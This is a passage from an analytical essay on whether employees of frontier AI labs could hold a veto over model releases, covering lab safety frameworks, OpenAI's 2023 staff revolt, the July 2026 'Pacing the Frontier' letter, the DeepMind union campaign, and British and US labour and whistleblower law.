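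OpenAI's record is also mixed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for reducing risk, but also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and "still keep safeguards at a level more protective". These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements quietly, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. After the pause of August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework again and required stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training.

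Google DeepMind has published four versions of its safety framework since May 2024, according to its *Frontier safety*. In the second, from February 2025, it wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Most of the changes in April 2026 made the framework stricter. The company added lower capability levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, and raised the standard of security against misuse.

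### What technical staff can do

Technical staff influence every release because they run the tests and write the reports, but their formal rights are mostly to receive information, comment and complain. At Anthropic, their criticism of a Risk Report must reach the chief executive and the responsible officer before the decision, and the board and the Trust afterwards. Management therefore cannot easily hide strong internal opposition from the trustees.

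Anthropic's staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the responsible officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes an emergency channel and a forum for suggesting improvements. But an engineer who thinks a release is unwise, although it breaks no rule, can object to it but cannot block it.

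Anthropic has narrowed access to its unredacted Risk Reports. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to them. Now at least 200 employees get them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because it has grown and some of the material is highly sensitive. An elected committee would need guaranteed access to the unredacted versions.

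At OpenAI, some staff have something closer to a right to stop work. When the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Swedish safety representatives work on the same principle. But OpenAI's rule covers an activity in progress, such as a training run, and management chooses who applies it.

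Anthropic's employees also get a special class of stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that it would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Anthropic says it carries votes only on certain limited matters. Such a vote for staff is rare at an American company, but shareholders do not normally vote on product launches, so the stock is unlikely to help anyone stop a model release.

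### The case for leaving the decision with executives

If a chief executive approves a release that goes badly wrong, the board, the courts and the public know whom to hold responsible. A committee that votes six to three spreads the blame among its members, who may face no consequences. Avia's statute withheld decision rights from its council for a similar reason.

Executives also know things that most engineers do not, such as what the company has learned about rivals, security threats and its contracts. If Anthropic is right that one lab stopping on its own can sometimes increase the danger, whoever decides has to weigh all of this, which takes more than skill at testing models. Giving this information to an elected committee would put more secrets at risk.

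Executives can also act faster and more widely. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted some of the computing in its research clusters, and it later held back its largest training run. A committee that could veto only releases could not have ordered either step.

These are good arguments for having one person make the decision, but they hold only if somebody can hold that person accountable. Ordinary shareholders cannot at Anthropic, where the founders have most of the votes, so the task falls to the Trust and the directors it chooses. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. An executive may also have more to gain from a launch than almost anyone else, and must often judge evidence that could support either decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control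 of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

A strong chief executive could still be subject to a veto, as German employers are. It is less clear whether elected staff would use one better than trustees or a board committee would. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in a release, but they depend on the company's briefings. Engineers can see the test results directly, but many of them own shares in the company.

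## Would staff use a veto for safety? OpenAI in 2023 and the employee letter of July 2026

The best-known use of employee power at an AI lab overturned a decision by a board with a safety mandate. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. In July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees signed a letter warning that AI development might outrun human control. The two episodes suggest different answers about whether staff would use a veto over releases for safety, and neither is direct evidence.

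### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its directors were responsible for its mission to benefit humanity. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on its leaders keeping the board informed.

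On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, had sent the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Another director, Helen Toner, testified that the board was concerned about Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). But at the time, the board told staff little more than that Altman had not been candid with it.

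McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced a new subsidiary that the two men would run. Investors were meanwhile trying to get Altman reinstated, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

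On Monday the employees sent the board a letter. They called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and said they might resign and join the subsidiary, where Microsoft had promised them all jobs, as Personnel Today reported. They wanted the board to reinstate Altman and then resign. By that night 747 of the 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Sutskever.

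Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Fortune (2023) described two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, as more investor-friendly. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run a lab without engineers, and the engineers could work elsewhere. The threat of disruption had helped the Czechoslovak councils last longer, but at OpenAI staff used it to defeat the directors whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit.

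The staff revolt was an imperfect test of a safety veto. Toner said the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023), and nobody asked the staff whether a particular model was dangerous. Still, a board that held back a major release could provoke the same reaction, especially if it could not explain the danger without revealing secrets. OpenAI's present safety committee has a clearer right to halt a release than the old board, but it could face a similar revolt.

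### Why nearly everyone signed

Few signatories have explained themselves under oath. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed, though she testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). At least two of the most senior signatories demanded Altman's return despite serious doubts about him.

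Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of misunderstandings. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, and the judge dismissed the claims, so the trial did not settle who was right.

Anger at the board also played a part. The signatories complained in the letter that the directors had put the staff's work at risk and lacked competence and judgement. Someone with no strong feelings about Altman could have signed purely out of anger that the board had removed a chief executive without a proper explanation.

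Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December and the money had not yet arrived, according to Fortune (2023), so it could still have fallen through. Anyone hoping to sell had a reason to want the old leadership back quickly. We do not know how many signed for the money, and people who simply believed in the company would have signed too.

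Loyalty and fear are harder to separate. Many employees liked Altman, who had said in an interview before the crisis that he approved every hire. But Toner said in 2024 that people were afraid to oppose him, and that staff had been led to expect either his return or the end of the company. Managers were among the signatories and could ask their teams to sign. By Monday night only 23 names were missing, so it would not have been hard to work out who had not signed.

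Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, was among those who refused to sign. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi mentions the refusal when summarizing Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal, but warns that this is only one side of the story. The idea that many employees signed out of fear remains conjecture.

### How investors can reach the staff

OpenAI's investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but they controlled two things employees wanted, a buyer for their shares and another job. Microsoft's promise of jobs made the threat to resign believable, because employees could leave together and keep working for Altman. Rivals also helped, as when Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who moved there. A Fortune reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter,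 which, if true, would mean that investors took a direct part in the employees' campaign.

Investors could put pressure on a staff veto in the same way without changing the rules. Suppose an elected committee of nine holds back a model a week before investors are due to buy shares from employees. The investors could postpone the purchase until the lab sets a new release date. Hundreds of disappointed colleagues would then lobby the committee, so the investors would not have to. A stock market listing would weaken the investors' influence, since employees could sell to anyone, but employees would also see the share price fall on the day the committee announced a delay.

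OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 Thrive offer. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion by then, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that his stake was worth more than $50 million. Most employees surely have far less, but selling their shares can still pay for a house.

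### What lab employees asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

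The signatories asked for preparations for a slowdown. They did not ask any company to slow down at once, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The signatories' published comments are more varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while a colleague who was proud to have signed opposed stopping.

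Someone could sincerely sign this letter and still vote to release their own lab's next model, and the two positions are consistent given the letter's point about competition. To learn whether staff would use a veto, we would need to know what they would do without competition from other labs.

The signatories were also not defying their managers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and both companies endorsed the letter. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The letter is good evidence that many employees are worried, but not that they would overrule a chief executive who wanted to launch.

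### Why a share of signatures is not a vote

On the evening the letter appeared, Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three employers and divided them by the number of staff shown on LinkedIn. The figures appear in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
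| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google's AI staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The staff numbers are rough because some employees have no LinkedIn profile and some former employees never update theirs. They also cover far more than technical staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list made the same day, includes recruiters, salespeople, and at least one signatory from Google Cloud, who may not belong in the Google total. If only half of Anthropic's staff were technical, but nearly all its signatories were, close to 20 percent of its technical staff would have signed.

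The count also came early. The total across all employers had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

Even with better numbers, we could not treat the letter as a ballot, because people could only sign or do nothing. We cannot tell an opponent from someone who was on holiday, disliked the wording or never signs letters, so we cannot conclude that 90 percent of Anthropic's staff were against it. The 97 percent at OpenAI in 2023 was not a ballot result either, because people signed within hours, where their managers could see, and nobody organised a campaign for the other side.

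Visibility may have mattered in 2026 too. Of the 1,134 signatories on akrolsmir's list, 267 were anonymous, although senior leaders at several of the companies had signed under their own names. Some of the anonymous signatories probably just valued their privacy, but others may have feared for their careers. A letter criticising management would presumably frighten more staff.

The wording also affected the result. thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, thinks far fewer people would have signed it if it had used the word "stop". Holding back a model means stopping something, at least for a while, so a vote to do that could well get less support than the letter did. It could also get more if the committee had just seen a model fail a serious test, because a specific danger is easier to act on than a general one.

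### Why staff might be less cautious than management

Staff may care less about safety than the people who run the lab do. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the directors responsible for the mission, and in 2026 Anthropic's management called for a way to pause before employees did in their letter. Three things could make a workforce less cautious over time, even if everyone acts in good faith.

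The first is who joins, since people who think it reckless to build advanced AI seldom apply to a lab, and managers choose among those who do. Safety-minded applicants may also prefer one lab to another. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, and its higher share of signatures might partly reflect this sorting, but might equally reflect Amodei's signature or better organising.

The people who worry most also tend to leave. Campbell testified that OpenAI dissolved her team, AGI Readiness, at the end of 2024. Its members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. Each such departure removes a likely vote for caution. After several safety researchers left earlier that year, Fortune (2024) noted that many dozens remained, but that it was unclear whether they shared the concerns of those who had gone or felt able to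 voice them.

The safety staff who remain are a small minority. Jeremy Zico Kolter, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. That is about 2 percent of the LinkedIn total. Kolter also said that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit before safety, so he might not see the small number as a problem. But if all staff voted for a committee, the safety teams could not elect anyone without votes from other teams.

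Equity is the third influence. Unvested equity, which the company has promised but will hand over only if the employee stays, gives staff a reason to care about the company's value and to avoid losing their jobs. Even vested equity, which employees have already earned, has not always been secure. Fortune (2024) reported on OpenAI exit agreements that put it at risk, and on Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was prepared to give up his equity when he left. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

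Some people do act against their financial interest. In 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to submit arguments to the court in Musk's case. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot if Musk won. Joining that request is stronger evidence of conviction than signing the July letter, which didn't obviously put anyone's shares at risk.

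Equity should also tempt executives at least as much as staff. At the trial, Musk's lawyer put Brockman's stake at about $30 billion. Money may sway a billionaire less than it sways an engineer with a mortgage, but that would be a weak reason to trust executives over staff.

### What a one-month delay could cost an engineer

The following figures are invented to illustrate the size of the incentive. An engineer on the committee of nine earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million in equity, of which $800,000 has not vested. The other eight members are split four to four on whether to hold back a model for a month, so her vote decides.

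She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the delay will reduce the company's value by 1 percent. She also sees a 10 percent chance that a rival will take important customers and the value will fall by 20 percent. Her expected loss is:

$2,000,000 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20) = $58,000

That is more than two months' salary. If she ruled out the larger fall and was sure of the smaller one, she would lose $20,000. The same percentages would cost an executive with a $30 billion stake $870 million.

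Her colleagues would lose money too, and they decide whether she keeps her seat. If 1,000 of them had the same holdings, her vote would cost them $58 million in total. Management could put even more pressure on her. If she thought there was a 10 percent chance of losing her job and unvested equity over the vote, her expected loss would rise by another $80,000.

Equity can also be a reason for caution. Suppose she sees a 5 percent chance that an immediate release will cause a scandal that halves the company's value, and that a month's work would remove the danger. Releasing now would cost her an expected $50,000, which nearly cancels the $58,000. But her shares give her a reason to prevent harm only if the company would pay for it, which it wouldn't if, for example, the victim never found out that the model was involved.

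### What could make a staff veto work better

A staff veto could be useful even if the average employee were less cautious than the chief executive. The committee could stop a release but could not force one, so it would add protection whenever it saw a danger that management had dismissed. If the committee saw no danger, management could still hold the model back. The main risk is that executives would treat the committee's consent as proof of safety and relax their own checks.

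A secret ballot would remove some of the pressure employees faced in 2023. They could elect the committee without their managers learning how they had voted, as the workers at ČKD in Prague planned to do in 1968. Secrecy would protect the committee's nine members less well, because a unanimous decision reveals everyone's vote. It also wouldn't change the financial incentive created by equity, since a delay would cost an employee the same amount even if their vote stayed secret.

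In 2023 OpenAI's employees had to choose between their chief executive and the possible collapse of their company. A committee whose mandate was limited to safety could instead be asked to decide whether the evidence shows that a model meets a standard set before testing, and to publish its reasons inside the lab. Members could then tell angry colleagues that the rules barred them from considering the share price. The limit would also reassure management that the committee could not use a delay to bargain over pay. But one argument against a delay, that a less careful rival will fill the gap, is about both safety and business, and the committee would have to decide whether to consider it.

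The lab could also keep members' pay from depending on the release. It could buy their vested shares at a fixed price when they took office, replace their unvested shares with cash paid however they voted, and guarantee their jobs for some years afterwards. If nine engineers each held $2 million in equity, the total would be $18 million, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, are a precedent.

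Such terms might put off people who expect the shares to rise sharply, which could be an advantage. Choosing members by lottery would bring in employees who would never stand for election, but they would still be people management had hired. Neither method would change the incentives of everyone else at the lab. Colleagues who still held equity could vote out an elected member after a costly delay, so members might need a single fixed term. That would also make it harder for staff to remove someone who used the veto badly.

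## Google DeepMind's union campaign and what staff may bargain over

Employees at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to form a union that would have a say in how the company uses its AI. They object mainly to military contracts rather than the release of unsafe models. No union has yet won recognition at a leading AI lab, but the DeepMind campaign shows how far ordinary employment law would help staff who wanted a veto.

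### How the campaign began

DeepMind's founders first tried to rule out military work by contract. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Google agreed when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that armed forces would never use the company's technology. Google also agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built, but the board met in 2015 and never again.

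Staff protests worked better for a while. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone operations, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and publicly committed not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Palantir took over the work, so the protests probably did not change what the Pentagon got.

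Google dropped the commitment in February 2025. DeepMind staff began to organise in response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Protest had become riskier by then, because Google had fired 50 employees in 2024 after they protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 more than 600 employees asked the company to refuse classified military work, but in late April it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks.

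A week later the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. Nolan (2026) points out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the staff as a whole had not voted. The union does not seem to have published its membership at DeepMind, so we can infer little from the 98 percent about the rest of the office. The members wrote to management, giving it ten working days to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, or agree to mediated talks.

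### From talks to an application for a ballot

On 19 May management refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. The Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) and expected a formal ballot within months.

The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had sent human resources and labour relations staff, who treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question.

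On 12 November 2026 the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles recognition disputes in Britain. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. As of 1 December staff had not voted. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that they would vote "soon", but neither Steinhorn nor WIRED reported a date.

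The unions would win recognition if more people voted for it than against it. The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. If 601 of 1,200 employees voted, 301 votes would be enough to win, but that is only about a quarter of the staff and would be a weak basis for a strike.

Nolan puts the group at about 1,000 people, the CWU at "over 1,000" and Steinhorn at 1,200. Most likely, 1,200 people work in the London office and about 1,000 of them have the product-focused jobs that, according to WIRED, the application covers, though Steinhorn writes that the union would negotiate for all 1,200. If the two sides disagree, the committee can decide who belongs to the bargaining unit, the group a union represents. It is doing so for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, where the parties could not agree about managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope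 negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The boundary would matter for a safety veto because a unit limited to product jobs might leave out some of the researchers who test models for danger.

The process can be slow, and unions often lose. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to recognition. The same two unions had brought an earlier case against Google UK, listed in the committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), but in May 2026 Google still recognised no union there. Recruiting has since become easier. A new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google is letting another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

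### How a right to refuse differs from a veto

The organisers want Google to restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance, stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and set up an independent ethics body. They also want employees to be able to refuse work on moral grounds. Steinhorn reports that they hope to secure this right in a collective agreement, so that staff could withdraw from work on technology that might help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

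An individual right to refuse work, unlike a veto, does not by itself stop a project. Suppose 200 engineers are adapting a model for a military customer and 40 refuse. Management can assign the work to the other 160 and perhaps finish a little late. A committee with a veto over the release could block it even if all 200 engineers wanted to continue. But one engineer can refuse without persuading a majority, and if only three people know how to do a job, their refusal may halt it in practice.

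The right is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Google gave the Pentagon access to Gemini, which it also sells to many other customers. An engineer could decline to adapt Gemini for a drone, but if she makes it better at interpreting images, she improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon. She might have to refuse most of her job to avoid contributing to military uses at all. A veto over releases could hold Gemini back from everyone until it met a safety standard, but it would not control which customers Google accepted after that.

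Some of the staff's other ideas come closer to a decision right. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union might win a seat in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or on Alphabet's board. A seat on the Launch Review forum, which approves DeepMind's releases, would give staff early information and a chance to argue, but it would give them a veto only if the forum's decisions had to be unanimous. The proposed ethics body could also hold a veto, but if outsiders filled it, the veto would not belong to staff.

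### Pay, hours and holidays

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management argues that employees may negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, and not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Management is broadly right about what British law can force the company to negotiate, though the law also covers pay in general. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, if the arbitration committee compels an employer to recognise a union, the employer must hold "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays". The unions accept this limit in their own paperwork, since Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining on the same three subjects.

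The Act allows an employer and a union to add any subject they both choose, before or after recognition, so management is wrong if it means that the law prevents bargaining over anything more. Google could negotiate over a right to refuse projects, or even a veto, but nobody can force it to.

Elsewhere, the Act defines collective bargaining more broadly, to include the allocation of work and the duties of employment. A right to refuse projects would fit that definition well, but Parliament excluded the broader definition from compulsory recognition. Google turned down voluntary recognition, leaving the unions with the compulsory route, which guarantees them least. A voluntary deal might not have gone further, though. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the unions had asked to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday".

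Judges have read the three subjects fairly broadly. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), a pilots' union wanted to negotiate over a detailed system for drawing up rosters. The airline argued that it only had to discuss proposals that would become contractual rights of individual pilots, and the High Court agreed. The Court of Appeal allowed the union's appeal, with Lord Justice Underhill finding nothing in the wording to support that limit, according to Employment Cases Update, a law reporting site.

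DeepMind's unions might use this reading to approach the problem indirectly, by proposing that nobody lose a bonus for declining a project, which relates to pay, or that staff work no extra hours in the weeks before a launch. The first term would make it easier to refuse work, and the second would make it harder to rush testing. But it is hard to see how the decision to release a model could itself relate to pay, hours or holidays.

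Even on those subjects, the employer must negotiate but need not agree. If it does agree, staff may be unable to enforce the result. The Jet2 judgment discusses an earlier case in which British Airways had promised its crews a minimum number of cabin staff on each flight. The court in that case held in 2010 that individual crew members could not enforce the promise, because a few people could then have grounded a plane, with disastrous consequences for the airline. It treated the promise as "binding only in honour", though the airline risked industrial action if it broke its word. A judge could well take the same view of a clause that let a few engineers stop a launch, unless the lab had clearly accepted that result.

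The remaining option is a strike, but British law protects strikers only after a proper ballot and notice to the employer, and only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. A strike for a right to refuse projects might be protected, but one to make Google cancel a contract, or withdraw a model that is dangerous to the public, would be less likely to qualify.

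### What American law makes harder

Most of the leading labs are American, and their staff have little experience of unions. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 percent of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* reports that unions elsewhere have already negotiated limits on workplace surveillance and protection against job losses from AI. Those safeguards cover how an employer treats its own workers, whereas a veto over releases would face several further obstacles.

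The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. In *First National Maintenance Corporation v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over the fee and dismissed the workers it employed there. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain with their union over ending the contract, because the burden bargaining would place on running the business outweighed its likely benefit, but that it did have to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay.

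The Court also gave product type and design as an example of decisions that affect employment only indirectly. A decision to release a model looks much like a decision of that kind. A lab could still agree to discuss a veto, but under a 1958 Supreme Court ruling, a union may not hold up a whole agreement to get a term on which the employer has no duty to bargain. A right to refuse assignments is more likely to fall under that duty because it concerns the employee's own work.

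If staff won a veto over releases, they could lose the protection of US labor law. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), professors wanted a union, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they were managerial employees, whom the National Labor Relations Act does not protect. The professors effectively decided what the university taught, whom it admitted and how it graded. Justice Powell compared this to deciding what a factory makes, on what terms it sells and to which customers. Technical staff who decided whether and how a lab sold a model would fit that comparison closely.

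Before they join the committee of nine, its members are engineers who test models, and the Court accepted that professionals do not become managers just by using expert judgement in their ordinary work. Once they can overrule the chief executive on a release, the lab can argue that they now make company policy. If the labour board agreed, the lab could dismiss a member for organising a union without breaking the Act, and would have no duty to bargain with a union representing the members. The colleagues who elected them would probably keep their protection, because they would not decide on releases themselves. But if all the technical staff voted on each release, as the workers' assembly at ČKD in Prague was meant to vote on fundamental decisions, all of them could lose that protection.

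A lab cannot safely avoid this by giving the committee less power. In *Electromation* (1992), an Indiana manufacturer without a union had set up employee committees on subjects such as absenteeism, pay and smoking. The National Labor Relations Board ruled them unlawful. The Act forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation, a term that covers almost any employee body that deals with management over working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from creating unions they controlled in order to keep out independent ones. An American lab that paid for an elected committee to make proposals about workload, discipline and safety could break the same rule.

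In a 2001 case about committees at a can factory owned by Crown Cork & Seal, the US National Labor Relations Board found the committees lawful because they exercised real managerial authority and so were not "dealing with" management. A committee that makes decisions may therefore be lawful, but its members then look like managers, which puts their legal protection at risk. If a committee only makes proposals, its members keep that protection, but the committee may be unlawful if it discusses working conditions.

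Careful design might avoid both problems. If the committee judged only whether a model met a published safety standard, it would have no reason to discuss pay or discipline, and its members could argue that they were exercising professional judgement, not setting policy. The lab could also write into their contracts the job security that labour law might not give them. No court seems to have ruled on such a body, so its members would take a legal risk that German works councillors do not face.

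### What whistleblowers may do

Employees who cannot stop a release may still be able to warn someone about it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) protects certain employees of developers of the most advanced models from retaliation if they report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a person inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell those who use it what is being done about their reports.

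The law gives special protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson or an engineer on another team would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The special protection does not cover leaks to newspapers. A danger that could kill ten people would not count as catastrophic, and neither would a lawful military contract that an employee opposes on moral grounds. Most importantly, the lab can keep selling the model while officials consider an employee's report.

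Still, the right could strengthen a veto held by others, such as that of OpenAI's nonprofit. California's attorney general supervises the conditions under which the nonprofit can halt a release, and a warning from inside the company could show that management had misled the nonprofit's safety committee.

Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had taken part in DeepMind's union drive, resigned because she feared that the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She also published her employment agreement, which barred staff from ever criticising DeepMind. British law overrides such a clause for legally protected disclosures, but not for ordinary criticism. Steinhorn says that the company is now looking to amend the clause in existing contracts, and that employees think the bad publicity also made management more hesitant to oppose the union. Liguori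 may have won the concession on the clause faster than any legal procedure would have.

### Can researchers bargain without the law?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 that AI researchers are scarce enough to bargain without much help from the law. The labs' behaviour partly supports this. Lovely mentions pay packages worth billions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years and that its managers worry a lot about people leaving. New recruits are a poor substitute for those who leave, partly because the models may have changed by the time the recruits have learned the job. Liguori told Steinhorn that the labs "cannot afford strikes", because their systems need constant work.

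OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 without a union or statute, but they had the chief executive and the largest investor on their side. Staff who wanted to delay a profitable model would have neither ally and would risk their own equity.

Google's employees have had less success when they opposed management. They won in 2018, but their more recent letters did not stop the Pentagon deal. Current and former staff told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their position. This is consistent with Steinhorn's report of job security at DeepMind, since researchers there may be hard to replace while many other Google employees are not. A union of 1,200 people in London might therefore have more power than a petition signed by a larger group across the company.

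Resigning is a poor way to use that power. A contributor to the forum discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* notes that people who resign lose all their influence over the employer. Strikers keep that influence because they keep their jobs. Some DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would delay work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue minor updates so that managers would not notice. Managers would have little reason to concede anything if they did not know a dispute was under way, and a hidden slowdown would also lack the ballot and notice that British law requires.

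Researchers also have most power over models they have not yet built. Once a lab has trained and tested a model, a small team can put it on sale, so a walkout the day before a launch might not stop it. It would threaten the next model, and management might accept that risk to get the current one out. Lovely thinks staff may have a lot of influence over a Pentagon contract, but doubts they could stop a lab from building more powerful AI, because that is what the companies want most.

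Lovely also argues that this influence is near its peak, because labs are trying to build AI that can do the researchers' work. Automation might at first make researchers more powerful. If AI tools let one person do the work of five, the lab loses five times as much work when that person strikes. The advantage disappears once the tools can do the work without that person, and a lab with enough automated researchers could keep operating through a strike.

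There is good evidence that the labs are moving toward automated AI research. Lovely notes that METR, a research group that tests AI models, once found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but its follow-up work found that they now speed programmers up significantly. Anthropic's growing difficulty in ruling out automated AI research and the employees' July letter also point that way. In May, however, Lovely expected full automation to take until after the end of the year. DeepMind's fear of losing staff suggests that people there were still hard to replace in December, but that could change within the term of an ordinary collective agreement.

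DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that this is why they want a union now, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable. They are probably right about the timing, but recognition alone would not preserve their power. If the arbitration committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer normally cannot try to end recognition for three years, but it has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. An additional promise about refusing projects or delaying releases might not be legally enforceable, and Google would have less reason to keep it once a strike no longer hurt the company. Researchers who want a lasting veto would do better to use their bargaining power now, while they are hard to replace, to get the veto written into a company's charter or a statute that a court or regulator could still enforce later.

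## When the state presses a lab: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

A veto written into a lab's charter would bind its managers but not the government. In early 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude, and punished the company when it refused. Anthropic's management, not its staff, had set those limits, and they covered particular uses of the model rather than releases. The dispute is still the best evidence of the consequences a lab can face when the state objects to its refusal.

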